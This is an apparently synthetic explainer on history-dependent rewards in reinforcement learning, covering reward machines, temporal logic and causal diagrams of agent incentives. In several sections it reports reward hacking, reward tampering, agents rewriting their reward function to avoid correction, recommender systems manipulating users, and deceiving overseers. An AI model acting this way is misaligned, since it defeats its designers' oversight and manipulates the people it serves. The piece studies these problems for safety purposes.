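# History-Dependent Rewards and the Incentive to Manipulate

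## What is a history-dependent reward, and what counts as an incentive to manipulate?

Reinforcement learning trains computer systems by trial and error, using a numerical score called a reward. The reward usually depends on the system's current situation. A history-dependent reward also depends on earlier events. For example, a delivery robot might earn a point for reaching an office only if it went to the coffee machine first. Designers use such rewards because many tasks involve a sequence of steps. Safety researchers are also interested in them because a system rewarded for what happened, or for what somebody believes happened, may gain by interfering with the record or the person. It is not obvious whether adding memory to a reward makes that problem better or worse.

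### States, actions and returns

Researchers call the learner an agent and everything it interacts with the environment. At each time step $t$ the environment is in a state $s_t$, the agent takes an action $a_t$, and the environment moves to a new state and returns a reward $r_t$, which is a single number. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions: a mapping from states to actions, or to probabilities over actions. One run from start to finish produces a trajectory, the full sequence of states and actions with the rewards they earned. The history is the part of the trajectory that has already happened. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected return, where the return is

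$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, usually a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less. At $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 1 that arrives ten steps from now adds about 0.35 to the return.

A Markov decision process, the standard model in reinforcement learning, consists of states, actions, transition probabilities, a reward function and a discount factor (*Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, 2025). "Markov" means that the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action. Sutton and Barto (2018), in the standard textbook *Reinforcement Learning*, treat this as a requirement on the state rather than on the world, so the state must contain everything about the past that makes a difference to the future.

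A reward is state-based, or Markovian, if it depends only on the current state, or on the current state, action and next state. A history-dependent, or non-Markovian, reward depends on the whole sequence so far. *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* (2026) defines it as a map from state histories to rewards. *Decision-Theoretic Planning with non-Markovian Rewards* (2011) credits the formal model of these rewards to Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove, who published it in 1996.

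### The coffee robot and its one bit of memory

*Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) gives the example of a robot on a grid with a coffee machine in cell (3,6) and an office in cell (4,4). The robot earns a reward of 1 for visiting the machine and then the office. Starting from (4,6), it steps left to the machine, steps back right, goes down twice and earns 1. If it only goes down twice from the same starting cell, it earns 0, even though its last move, from (4,5) to (4,4), is identical. No function of the last move alone can give both rewards, so the reward is history-dependent.

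State augmentation fixes this by adding a variable to the state. Let $m$ be a bit that starts at 0 and switches to 1 when the robot enters the coffee cell. The state becomes the pair (cell, $m$), and the robot gets a reward of 1 when it enters the office with $m = 1$. The two final moves now start from different states, ((4,5), 1) and ((4,5), 0), so the reward again depends only on the current step. *Specifying Non-Markovian Rewards in MDPs Using LDL on Finite Traces (Preliminary Version)* (2017) uses the same method for a robot that answers a "bring-coffee" command, and notes that the new reward favours exactly the same behaviour as the old one.

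The agent needs the bit too, because on the successful trip the robot stands in (4,6) twice and has to go left the first time and down the second. A fixed policy that depends only on the cell cannot do both. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards* (Gaon and Brafman, 2019) gives an example of what goes wrong without the memory. A robot earns reward for coffee only if somebody asked for it and has not yet received it. An agent that treats this reward as depending only on the current state may learn never to make coffee, or always to make it, depending on how often people ask and how large the penalty is for making it.

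Gaon and Brafman say that such an augmentation exists except in pathological cases. The crude version puts the entire history into the state. That always suffices, but the state then grows with every step, and *Policy Gradient Methods for Non-Markovian Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls using the full history directly computationally intractable. The practical problem is therefore to find a small memory that holds enough of the history to make the reward Markovian. Reward machines are one answer, and *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) describes them as keeping just enough memory to do this.

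Whether a reward is Markovian therefore depends on what the state includes. If the state already records whether the robot is holding a cup from the machine, the coffee rule may need no extra bit. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that researchers often simplify by using one symbol for the agent's internal state, its observation and the hidden state of the world, which makes it easy to overlook the choice of what the state includes. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) suggests that for an agent acting in the wider world, the state might be that of the entire universe. The present state would then include every trace left by past events.

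The same rewards for the same behaviour can be described as history-dependent or not, so the label alone does not show whether the agent has an incentive to manipulate the reward. That depends on which variables determine the reward, where they are located, and whether the agent can change them.

### What a sum can and cannot express

Even when a reward depends only on the current state, the return depends on the whole trajectory, but only as a sum of the rewards at each step. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) state in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* that expected return is linear in state-action visit counts, which measure how often a policy takes each action in each state, with later visits discounted. Two policies with the same discounted counts therefore get the same expected return, however their visits are combined into trajectories.

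Early, Bewley and colleagues (2022), in *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning*, give formulas for ordinary and history-dependent returns. Leaving out discounting, the ordinary return is $\sum_t R(s_t, a_t)$. The history-dependent return is $\sum_t R(s_t, a_t, h_{t+1})$, where $h$ is a hidden memory that updates at every step from its previous value and the latest state and action. In one of their tasks, an agent earns reward for reaching a treasure only if it has first picked up a key in another zone. A model that scored each step independently predicted returns very poorly on their tasks.

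Early and colleagues suggest that $h$ can be a feature of the environment that the state leaves out, like the key in the treasure hunt. It can also be in the mind of the person who judges the behaviour, whose reaction to a new event depends on what they have already seen. In that case, influencing $h$ means influencing the person. Early and colleagues mention known quirks of human judgement such as anchoring and the peak-end rule, which is the tendency to rate an experience by its most intense moment and its end.

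Some objectives, such as the largest or smallest reward in a run or the Sharpe ratio from finance (average gain divided by its standard deviation), are not sums of the rewards at each step. In *Tackling Decision Processes with Non-Cumulative Objectives using Reinforcement Learning*, Nägele, Olle and colleagues (2024) show that added memory turns these objectives into ordinary sums. To maximise the minimum, let $h$ store the lowest reward so far, keep the first reward, and replace each later reward with the change in $h$. Rewards of 3, 1 and 4 become 3, −2 and 0, which add up to 1, the minimum. In the researchers' tests on a simulated moon lander, an agent penalised for its top speed during the flight found a consistently better trade-off between landing well and limiting top speed than an agent penalised for its squared speed at each step. The memory brought the reward closer to what the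 designers wanted, and the set-up gave the lander no way to falsify the record of its speed.

### Three different things called history-dependent

Discussions of manipulation use "history-dependent" for at least three arrangements, and an argument about one often fails for another.

In the coffee task, the reward rule is fixed from the start, and past events are one of its inputs.

In other systems, **past events decide which reward function applies**. Suppose the owner tells the robot on Monday whether to bring coffee or tea, and the answer fixes what earns reward for the rest of the week. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues write such a reward as $R(S_t; \Theta_t)$, where $\Theta_t$ is a parameter that feedback or updates can change. One of their hypothetical agents is supposed to learn whether its user wants rocks or diamonds, but finds that it can earn more by changing its own reward function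 and avoiding correction. Formally, one could treat $\Theta_t$ as one more memory variable in the state, but that would hide a difference between it and the coffee bit. The coffee bit only has to record a visit, whereas $\Theta_t$ is supposed to track what the user wants, so an agent that changes it has changed its own instructions.

Lastly, **training credits earlier actions with later rewards**. This happens under nearly every reward, including state-based ones. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) describes the credit assignment problem, which is working out which past actions deserve credit for an outcome, such as which moves won a game of Go. A robot rewarded for the state "coffee is on the desk" still learns to walk to the machine, because the later reward reinforces the earlier steps. By the same mechanism, it could learn to spend Monday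 making its owner crave coffee on Tuesday. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) gives the more familiar case of a recommender system, which cannot get a user addicted in one step but might do so over many. This point is about the optimisation horizon, meaning how many later steps' rewards training uses to reinforce an action, and it would hold even if the reward depended only on the current state.

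### Hacking, tampering, manipulation and deception

Reward hacking, the broadest of these terms, is behaviour that earns high reward but that the designer would reject if they understood it. If the coffee robot earns 1 per delivery and starts delivering one drop at a time, it is hacking its reward. Skalse and colleagues formalise this with two reward functions, a proxy that the agent optimises and a true reward that captures what the designer wants. Hacking occurs when optimising the proxy leads to poor performance on the true reward. A proxy is "unhackable" if raising its expected return can never lower the expected true return. Over the set of all stochastic policies, this holds only when one of the two functions is constant, so almost every useful proxy is hackable. The theorem does not show whether a given agent will find a way to hack its proxy.

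Agents find such gaps in practice. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) placed frontier language models in small grid worlds without training them on the task. The models scored well on the visible reward but underperformed on a hidden safety objective. Terminology varies. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) treats "specification gaming" as another name for reward hacking, while *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) keeps "reward hacking" for exploits during training and studies specification gaming in deployment.

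Reward tampering is a narrower term for when the agent interferes with the process that computes the reward, meaning its code, its inputs or the feedback that trains it. A robot that writes a 1 into its memory bit without visiting the machine has tampered, but the robot that delivers drops has not, because it leaves the scoring system alone. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues exclude gaming a reward function from the term. Their partly real example is Super Mario. In some versions, a particular sequence of moves makes the game run arbitrary code, which a capable agent could use to set its own score. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) counts tampering as one form of reward hacking. It places tampering, along with rewriting software tests, at the last level of a scale that begins with padding answers to please a judge.

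There is some evidence of tampering by language models, but it is limited. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews an experiment in which models were trained on a series of increasingly gameable tasks. The models then rewrote their own reward function in under one per cent of trials in the held-out environments, though nobody had trained them to do that. The paper also cautions that such a series of tasks may not arise naturally.

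Manipulation targets a person. Carroll and colleagues find no agreed definition, but describe four dimensions on which definitions differ: whether the system has an incentive to change the person, whether it acts with intent, whether the influence is covert, and whether it does harm. Covertness is the main feature that distinguishes manipulation from persuasion and coercion. If a person knows about the influence, it is persuasion when they accept it and coercion when they don't. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) also bases its definition on covertness. Under that definition, an AI system manipulates a user when it secretly influences what they think, feel or decide in order to serve an aim that is hidden from them. A definition that drops covertness and harm and counts all intentional influence is too broad, because it would include a program that orders mathematics exercises to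 help students learn faster, whose purpose is to change what students believe.

Manipulation overlaps with tampering when the person being manipulated supplies the reward. An agent that manipulates its user into giving better ratings, without serving the user better, is also tampering with its reward. Researchers call this feedback tampering.

Deception involves a misleading belief, but manipulation doesn't have to. Carroll and colleagues treat deception as a special case of manipulation. Their example of honest manipulation is someone who tells you about real recent plane crashes because they want to keep you off a plane. Definitions of deception differ mainly over whether it requires intent. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2023) requires that the deceiver intentionally cause the other party's decision, that the other party have a false belief, and that the deceiver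 not share that belief. In *AI Deception*, Chen, Fang and colleagues (2025) drop the intent requirement and define deception by its effects. A signal is deceptive if the receiver forms a belief at odds with the sender's own and acts reasonably on it, and the action benefits or could benefit the sender.

The two definitions can classify the same act differently. Suppose a cup is full but the robot's sensor registers it as empty. The robot reports a full cup, and the owner gives it credit. This is deception under the effects-based definition, because the owner's belief conflicts with the robot's, but not under the intent-based definition, because the owner's belief is true. Chen and colleagues also allow for sustained deception, in which a series of signals gradually leads a person's beliefs away from the facts. This matters most when the person judges a whole trajectory at the end.

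### Finding incentives with a causal diagram

All four terms describe behaviour rather than incentives, and Carroll and colleagues stress that neither guarantees the other. A system may never act on an incentive to manipulate because it has too little data, training or capacity. A language model may manipulate without gaining anything by it because it learned to do so from human text.

To locate incentives, researchers draw causal influence diagrams. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, define these as graphs with three kinds of node: decisions that the agent makes, utilities that it maximises, and other variables in the environment. An arrow into a variable or a utility stands for a possible causal influence; an arrow into a decision marks information available to the agent. Their recommender example needs only three nodes. The system chooses *posts*, the posts affect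 the user's *opinion*, and posts and opinion together affect *clicks*, which are the utility:

posts → opinion → clicks, with a second arrow straight from posts to clicks.

An agent has a control incentive over a variable if it can influence that variable and doing so can raise its objective. *Agent Incentives* formalizes this with a thought experiment in which the user sees the post chosen by an optimal policy but has the opinion that some other post would have produced. If expected clicks change for some choice of that other post, the agent has a control incentive over the user's opinion.

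Suppose a political post agitates the user and a neutral one leaves the user calm. Suppose also that agitated users click on political posts 50% of the time and calm users 30%, while everyone clicks on neutral posts 20% of the time. The best policy shows the political post, which gets 0.5 expected clicks. If the user saw the same post but had the calm opinion that the neutral post would have left, expected clicks would drop to 0.3. The agitation adds 0.2 expected clicks, so the system has a control incentive over the user's opinion.

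Everitt, Carey and colleagues prove that one can often rule out a control incentive without knowing the numbers. A diagram with a single decision admits a control incentive on a variable if and only if a directed path runs from the decision through that variable to a utility. "Admits" means that some choice of numbers would create the incentive, though the actual numbers may not. Without such a path, no choice of numbers can create it. If calm users also clicked on political posts 50% of the time, the incentive would be gone, even though the diagram could keep all its arrows.

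The test also helps identify repairs. The same paper proposes rewarding the recommender for *predicted* clicks, from a separate model of the user's original preferences. Changing the user's opinion then doesn't increase the reward, as long as the model does not reflect the effect of earlier posts. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega et al., 2019) analyses a question-answering system whose reward depends on being right. If people read and act on its answers, it can increase its reward through a self-fulfilling prophecy, such as predicting a bankruptcy that the prediction then causes. Stuart Armstrong proposes choosing at random between two modes. In one, people read the answer and the reward is always zero; in the other, nobody reads the answer and the reward depends on accuracy. Each mode cuts a different arrow on the path from answer to world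 to reward, so the system cannot increase its reward through its answer's effect on the world.

These guarantees depend on a correct causal diagram, so the designer must know the causal structure in advance. A designer who did not know about the Super Mario bug would have left out the relevant arrow. The method also doesn't measure how strong an incentive is or account for side effects. A recommender with no incentive to influence opinions may still change them as a by-product of pursuing another goal.

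In the coffee robot's diagram, a path runs from the robot's actions through the memory bit to the reward, so by the path test the diagram admits a control incentive over the bit. The designer wants this incentive, because it sends the robot to the coffee machine. It becomes a problem when the robot can also set the bit to 1 without visiting the machine, either by writing to its own storage or, if a person's memory serves as the bit, by giving that person a false report. A diagram with a single node for the bit doesn't distinguish these routes from a real visit. To distinguish them, the designer has to draw the visit and the record of the visit as separate nodes, then check which of them the reward depends on.

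## How do reward machines and temporal logic turn a history into a reward?

The coffee robot needed only one bit of memory, but someone still had to decide which event sets the bit and when to give a reward. For longer tasks, designers can write down these decisions as a reward machine or in temporal logic. A reward machine is a diagram of the stages of a task, with a reward on each arrow between stages. Temporal logic is a formal language in which the designer states the task as a sentence, which software then converts into a reward machine.

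### The parts of a reward machine

*Using Reward Machines for High-Level Task Specification and Decomposition in Reinforcement Learning* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2018) introduced reward machines, and *Reward Machines* (2020), by the same group, tidied up the definition. The designer starts with a vocabulary $\mathcal{P}$ of events that matter to the task. For the coffee robot these are *coffee*, *office* and *vase*, where *vase* means the robot has just stepped on a vase and broken it. A labelling function $L$ takes each move $(s, a, s')$ and returns a label $\sigma$, the set of events that happened on that move, which is usually empty.

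The machine itself consists of

- a finite set $U$ of machine states, one of which is the start state $u_0$, and a separate set $F$ of terminal states, which end the run;
- a transition function $\delta_u(u, \sigma)$, which gives the next machine state;
- a reward function $\delta_r(u, \sigma)$, which gives the reward for the step.

In the more general version, each machine state has a full reward function over the environment's states and actions, so the designer can also penalize the robot slightly for the energy it uses on every move.

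For "fetch coffee, then reach the office, never break a vase", two ordinary machine states are enough: $u_0$ for "no coffee yet" and $u_1$ for "has coffee". A *coffee* event moves the machine from $u_0$ to $u_1$. An *office* event in $u_1$ ends the run with a reward of 1, and a *vase* event in either state ends it with 0. The robot's successful trip from cell (4,6) then looks like this:

| Move | New cell | Label | Machine state | Reward |
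|---|---|---|---|---|
| left | (3,6) | {coffee} | $u_0 \to u_1$ | 0 |
| right | (4,6) | { } | $u_1 \to u_1$ | 0 |
| down | (4,5) | { } | $u_1 \to u_1$ | 0 |
| down | (4,4) | {office} | $u_1 \to$ end | 1 |

If the robot goes straight down instead, the labels are { } and {office}. An *office* event doesn't move the machine out of $u_0$, so the robot earns 0.

Any state-based reward needs only one machine state, because there is no history to remember. With more states, a machine can handle sequences, loops, conditions and subtasks that the agent may do in any order. But the number of states is finite. A machine can count to ten by having a state for each number, but it cannot give $n$ points for the $n$th cup of coffee if $n$ has no upper limit. A reward machine can distinguish two histories only if some regular expression can.

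### Learning on the product of environment and machine

The robot has to learn what to do in each pair $(s, u)$ of cell and machine state. The product of the environment and the machine is the Markov decision process whose states are these pairs. The office grid has 12 columns and 9 rows, so 108 cells become 216 pairs, leaving out the terminal states. If $p(s' \mid s, a)$ is the probability that action $a$ takes the robot from $s$ to $s'$, then in the product

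$$p'\big((s', u') \mid (s, u), a\big) = \begin{cases} p(s' \mid s, a) & \text{if } u' = \delta_u(u, L(s, a, s')) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The probability on the right does not involve the machine state $u$, so $u$ never changes how the world responds. The robot's actions change $u$ only through the labels and never write to it directly. This is an assumption about how someone will build the system, and the mathematics does not enforce it. If it holds, the labelling function is where a false record could get in.

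Because the reward is Markovian on the product, standard algorithms work on it. Q-learning, one of the oldest, keeps an estimate $Q(s, u, a)$ of the discounted reward the agent will collect if it takes action $a$ in the pair $(s, u)$ and acts as well as possible afterwards. After each step it moves the estimate a fraction $\alpha$ of the way towards what the step revealed:

$$Q(s,u,a) \leftarrow Q(s,u,a) + \alpha \left[ r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',u',a') - Q(s,u,a) \right].$$

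On a step that ends the run, the term with $\gamma$ drops out. At $\gamma = 0.9$, the estimate for going down with coffee settles at 1 from (4,5) and at 0.9 from (4,6). The estimate for going left from (4,6) without coffee settles at $0.9^3 \approx 0.73$. The robot therefore learns different actions for the same cell, depending on whether it has coffee.

So far the algorithm has treated the machine as one more thing to observe. Toro Icarte and colleagues also give the agent the machine's rules, so it can learn what a move would have done in other machine states. Suppose that early in training, with all estimates at 0 and $\alpha = 0.5$, the robot wanders from (4,5) into the office without coffee. Ordinary Q-learning updates only the estimate for $u_0$, which stays at 0 because the reward was 0. But the agent can tell from the rules that the same move in $u_1$ would have earned a reward of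 1, so it can also update $Q((4,5), u_1, \text{down})$ from 0 to 0.5, even though the robot has never carried coffee. Toro Icarte and colleagues call this method counterfactual experiences for reward machines (CRM). After every real step, it generates one experience for each machine state and learns from all of them. Their earlier algorithm, QRM, keeps separate estimates for each machine state and performs the same updates as CRM when the estimates are stored in tables.

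This is valid because the environment's transitions do not depend on $u$. The move from (4,5) to (4,4) would have gone the same way in any machine state, so each invented experience still follows the true probabilities, and Q-learning's usual guarantee of reaching an optimal policy still holds. The argument would fail if the machine state were an owner's belief about whether the robot has coffee, and the owner opened the office door only when they believed it did.

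In one of the group's tests, a simulated cheetah-like robot had to run back and forth between two points as often as it could in 1,000 steps. With CRM, it averaged nine laps by the end of training. Without CRM, the same algorithm was still no better than random after 30 million steps. The method needs more computation, since each step produces one update per machine state, and it helps only when the invented experiences contain rewards that the real ones lack. CRM was unreliable on a second cheetah task, a long chain of checkpoints with a single reward at the end.

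A method that splits the task up did best on that chain. It trains a separate policy for each arrow of the reward machine, with a bonus for completing the arrow, and a higher-level policy that chooses among them. It often learned faster than CRM, but on other tasks it settled on worse behaviour. In the office, it sends the robot to the nearest coffee machine even when using one further away would make the whole trip shorter, because the policy for fetching coffee gets no reward for what happens afterwards.

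The machine's rules can also supply intermediate rewards. Reward shaping adds $\gamma\Phi(u') - \Phi(u)$ to the reward when the machine goes from state $u$ to $u'$, where $\Phi$ assigns a number to each machine state. An older theorem guarantees that this leaves the optimal policies unchanged. Toro Icarte and colleagues compute $\Phi$ from the machine alone. For the coffee task at $\gamma = 0.9$, this gives $-0.9$ in $u_0$, $-1$ in $u_1$ and 0 at the end. The robot then receives 0.09 for each uneventful step without coffee, 0.1 for each uneventful step with it, and 2 for delivering it. It also receives 0.9 for breaking a vase before it has coffee.

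That last number is harmless over a whole run, although it looks like a mistake. Wandering forever without coffee earns $0.09 + 0.9 \times 0.09 + \dots = 0.9$, the same as smashing a vase immediately, while the four-step delivery earns about 1.63. The shaping adds 0.9 to every policy's return from the start, so their ranking doesn't change. The reward on a single step is therefore a poor guide to what a history-dependent reward encourages.

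### Writing the task as a formula

Drawing a machine by hand gets tedious when a task has many conditions. Linear temporal logic (LTL) lets the designer write the conditions instead. A formula combines the events in the vocabulary with "not" ($\neg$), "and" ($\wedge$), "if … then" ($\to$) and four operators about time:

| Operator | True at a given step if | Example |
|---|---|---|
| next, $\mathbf{X}\varphi$ | $\varphi$ holds at the following step | $\mathbf{X}\,\text{office}$: in the office one step from now |
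| always, $\mathbf{G}\varphi$ | $\varphi$ holds now and at every later step | $\mathbf{G}\neg\text{vase}$: never break a vase |
| eventually, $\mathbf{F}\varphi$ | $\varphi$ holds now or at some later step | $\mathbf{F}\,\text{coffee}$: get coffee at some point |
| until, $\varphi\,\mathbf{U}\,\psi$ | $\psi$ holds now or later, and $\varphi$ holds at every step before that | $\neg\text{office}\;\mathbf{U}\;\text{coffee}$: stay out of the office until there is coffee |

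The coffee task becomes

$$\mathbf{G}\neg\text{vase} \;\wedge\; \mathbf{F}(\text{coffee} \wedge \mathbf{F}\,\text{office}).$$

The nested "eventually" requires the robot to reach the office at or after the moment it gets the coffee. If two events could happen at once, the designer can add "next" to require the second to come later. *Skill Machines* (Nangue Tasse, Jarvis and colleagues, 2022) writes "go to a button and then to a cylinder, never entering a blue region" as $\mathbf{F}(\text{button} \wedge \mathbf{X}\mathbf{F}\,\text{cylinder}) \wedge \mathbf{G}\neg\text{blue}$, so a robot near both objects at once has not yet finished.

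*LTL and Beyond* (2019) turns temporal logic formulas into rewards by pairing each formula with a number, which the agent receives as reward at every step where its history so far satisfies the formula. The formulas must use the finite-trace version of LTL, which describes sequences that end, because the history at any step is finite.

With that rule, the coffee formula above has a flaw. Once the robot has delivered a cup, its history satisfies the formula at that step and at every step afterwards, as long as it breaks nothing. At $\gamma = 0.9$, standing still forever after one delivery is worth 10 instead of 1. *LTL and Beyond* closes the gap with one more condition:

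$$\mathbf{G}\big(\text{coffee} \to \mathbf{G}(\text{office} \leftrightarrow \text{final})\big).$$

Here $\leftrightarrow$ means "exactly when", and *final* is true only at the last step of the sequence. After the robot has coffee, it may be in the office only at the last step. The four-step history satisfies this condition. After a fifth step, the office visit is no longer last, so the history fails the condition and the rewards stop.

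The translation into a reward machine has two stages. Software first turns the formula into a deterministic finite automaton, which is a set of states and arrows like a reward machine, except that it has accepting states in place of rewards. A sequence satisfies the formula exactly when it leaves the automaton in an accepting state. For the full coffee formula, four states are enough:

- *waiting*, before the robot has coffee;
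- *carrying*, which the automaton enters on a coffee event;
- *delivered*, which it enters from *carrying* on an office event, and which is the only accepting state;
- *dead*, which it enters whenever the robot breaks a vase, or on any step after a delivery, and never leaves.

The second stage attaches a reward of 1 to every arrow into *delivered* and 0 to all the others. The result behaves exactly like the machine in the first table, with *delivered* and *dead* as its terminal states. If the designer has several formulas with different rewards, the reward machine runs their automata side by side and adds up the rewards.

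The drawback is that, in the worst case, the automaton grows doubly exponentially with the formula's length $n$, roughly like $2^{2^n}$, which passes four billion at $n = 5$. *LTL and Beyond* reports, however, that existing tools work well in practice. Running automata side by side also multiplies their states, so four automata with four states each can need 256 combined states.

### What changes when the run never ends

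LTL was originally designed for infinite sequences, and some of its formulas make sense only for them. For example, $\mathbf{G}\mathbf{F}\,\text{coffee}$ ("always eventually coffee") requires the robot to keep returning to the coffee machine forever, so no finite history could prove or refute it. Automata for such formulas accept or reject a run according to which states it visits infinitely often. There is therefore no moment at which the agent has succeeded and should receive a reward.

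Even simple formulas can be hard to translate into discounted rewards. Suppose a short cut gets the robot to the office on its first move half the time and breaks a vase the other half, while a detour always succeeds but takes ten steps longer. The detour satisfies the formula "reach the office eventually and never break a vase" with probability 1, and the short cut with probability 0.5. But under a reward of 1 for arriving, discounted at $\gamma = 0.9$, the short cut has an expected value of 0.5 and the detour only $0.9^{10} \approx 0.35$. Raising $\gamma$ to 0.99 fixes this case, but a detour of 100 steps would still have a value of only about 0.37. The designer usually does not know in advance how long the detours are, and *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (2024) cites a proof that no general translation from LTL to discounted rewards exists.

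The same paper also considers the long-run average reward per step, which does not favour earlier rewards over later ones. Its example is a car that should visit a petrol station exactly once. A car that goes once and then stays at home forever has the same long-run average as a car that never goes, because a single trip does not change an average over infinitely many steps, so no state-based reward can distinguish the two. A reward machine can distinguish them with three states, for no visits, one visit and more than one, if it gives a reward of 1 at every step spent in the one-visit state. The paper proves that for every LTL formula there is a reward machine such that any policy with the highest long-run average also has the highest probability of satisfying the formula.

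The translation works only if the machine sees the environment's actual states and actions, because earlier work had shown that it is impossible for machines that receive only the labels. Even then, the agent is sure to learn an optimal policy only as its experience grows without limit. For some levels of accuracy and confidence, no algorithm can guarantee a nearly optimal policy after any fixed amount of training. Shao (2025), in *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees*, criticizes earlier algorithms with optimality guarantees on practical grounds, because they need a great deal of data and depend on settings that nobody knows how to choose.

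With the usual discounting, reward machines and LTL can each express a task that the other cannot. Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023) prove this in *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, which compares 17 ways of stating an objective by the rankings of policies each can produce. The definitions suggest why. An LTL objective is the probability that a formula is true, so it cannot weigh a large gain against a small one. A discounted reward machine can, but it cannot treat step ten and step ten million alike. The most expressive formalisms in the comparison include arbitrary functions from whole trajectories to numbers. These can rank histories in any way, but the researchers consider them generally intractable to optimise.

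*Omega-Regular Reward Machines* (2023) combines the two. The agent's first priority is to satisfy a condition on the infinite run, and its second is to maximize a discounted reward. The agent may then have no best policy. Suppose it chooses *a* or *b* at every step, earns 1 for each *a*, and must choose *b* infinitely often. With a discount factor of 0.9, it can get a return arbitrarily close to 10 by delaying the first *b*, but it can't reach 10 because it must eventually choose *b*.

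### When nobody can write the rule

Reward machines and temporal logic formulas both require someone to name the events and state the rule. Often people can't do either, but they can score a finished piece of behaviour. Early and colleagues train a model to recover a hidden memory $h$, which plays the same role as the machine state $u$, from such scores alone.

Their model is a recurrent neural network, which carries a list of numbers from one step to the next. At each step it updates the list and outputs a predicted reward. Training adjusts the network so that the predicted rewards over a trajectory add up to that trajectory's label, by minimising

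$$\sum_i \Big( G_i - \sum_t R'(s_{i,t}, a_{i,t}, h'_{i,t+1}) \Big)^2,$$

where $G_i$ is the label of trajectory $i$, and $R'$ and $h'$ are the network's estimates of the reward and the memory. Nobody labels individual steps. In one task a treasure zone costs the agent a point per step for the first half of the run and earns it a point per step in the second half, and the agent sees only its own position. In another, the treasure's value depends on how long the agent has spent in a charging zone. The network has to work out from the totals that a clock or a charge level exists.

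Like a reward machine, the trained network then supplies the reward and appends its memory to the state so that the agent can act on it. Agents trained in this way matched, and sometimes beat, agents with direct access to the true memory and rewards. But the labels came from programmed scoring rules rather than people, and the researchers knew beforehand that a memory of two numbers would be enough for every task. A person's memory of a long run might need more than two numbers, and the experiments did not test that.

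Language models learn from whole-trajectory scores on a much larger scale. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a reward model on people's judgements and then train the language model to score well on it. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that these reward models typically score complete responses. The language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and its state at each point is the prompt plus everything it has written so far, so the state already contains the history and no extra memory is needed. However, the reward model is a neural network without a readable rule like a reward machine's, where a designer can check which events cause a move from $u_0$ to $u_1$.

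### Machines learned from data or written by language models

Recent work tries to keep the machine readable without having to design it by hand. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* presents a method that learns the machine from sequences of events the agent has produced. Each sequence ended in success, in a dead end, or without a result. A logic-based search looks for a short set of rules defining a machine that finishes in an accepting state for successes, a rejecting state for dead ends, and neither for the rest. The search may leave a few sequences unexplained if that makes the rules simpler, but it incurs a penalty for doing so. Whenever the agent produces a sequence that appears to contradict the current machine, the search runs again, so the machine and the policy develop together.

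The event detectors in these tests were unreliable, a problem that *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) also studies. Agents with learned machines still performed about as well as agents with handcrafted ones, and better than agents that relied on a recurrent network for memory. But the method needs a signal for when the task has succeeded, and if that signal is wrong, the learned machine will include the error in its rules.

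Language models offer another way to avoid drawing the reward machine by hand. *ARM-FM* (2025) uses foundation models, which are large models trained on broad data, to generate reward machines automatically. *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models* (2026) also divides a task into stages, but without automata. A language model splits the task into short subtasks and writes a reward for each. Earlier systems had the language model write one piece of reward code for the whole task, which the paper argues made the code complicated and often required human feedback or a long search to get right.

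Someone still has to check what the language model wrote, and a short, readable rule can contain an easily missed error, as the first version of the coffee formula did.

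## Which goals need a reward that remembers?

Reward machines take effort to write, and the coffee formula showed how easy it is to make a mistake, so it helps to know when a reward that depends only on the current step is enough.

### Farming a checkpoint

A boat moves around a circular track of 20 cells for 100 steps, going one cell clockwise or counter-clockwise at each step. Four of the cells are checkpoints, spaced five apart, and the boat starts one cell before the first of them. The designer wants clockwise laps and gives the boat 1 point whenever it enters a checkpoint. Five laps earn 20 points. But the boat can earn 50 points by moving back and forth between its starting cell and the first checkpoint, because it then enters a checkpoint every second step.

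A reward machine fixes this problem with four states, one for each checkpoint that could be next. It gives a reward only when the boat enters the checkpoint that is due. Shuttling then earns 1 point, while laps still earn 20.

The designer can get the same result without memory. Draw a line across the track just before each checkpoint, pay 1 for crossing it clockwise and take 1 away for crossing it counter-clockwise. Each move reveals its own direction, so this reward is state-based, and it cancels out when the boat shuttles. The undiscounted totals for the different rules are:

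| Reward rule | Shuttling | Clockwise laps | Counter-clockwise laps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for entering any checkpoint | 50 | 20 | 20 |
| 1 for entering any checkpoint clockwise | 50 | 20 | 0 |
| 1 for entering the checkpoint that is due | 1 | 20 | 6 |
| 1 for crossing a line clockwise, −1 for crossing it counter-clockwise | 0 | 20 | −20 |

The memoryless rule in the last row is arguably better than the reward machine. The machine rewards a boat for reaching the next checkpoint in the required order, even if the boat went the wrong way and took 15 steps instead of 5.

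The example is a variant of the well-known boat race in *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017), a small environment modelled on the video game CoastRunners. The original race uses the reward in the second row of the table, with 3 points for each clockwise entry, and on its track a boat that shuttles earns as much as one that drives laps. A hidden score counts clockwise motion minus counter-clockwise motion. Leike and colleagues note that the visible reward is not potential-shaped. Unlike the shaping bonuses described earlier, its points do not cancel when an agent retraces its steps.

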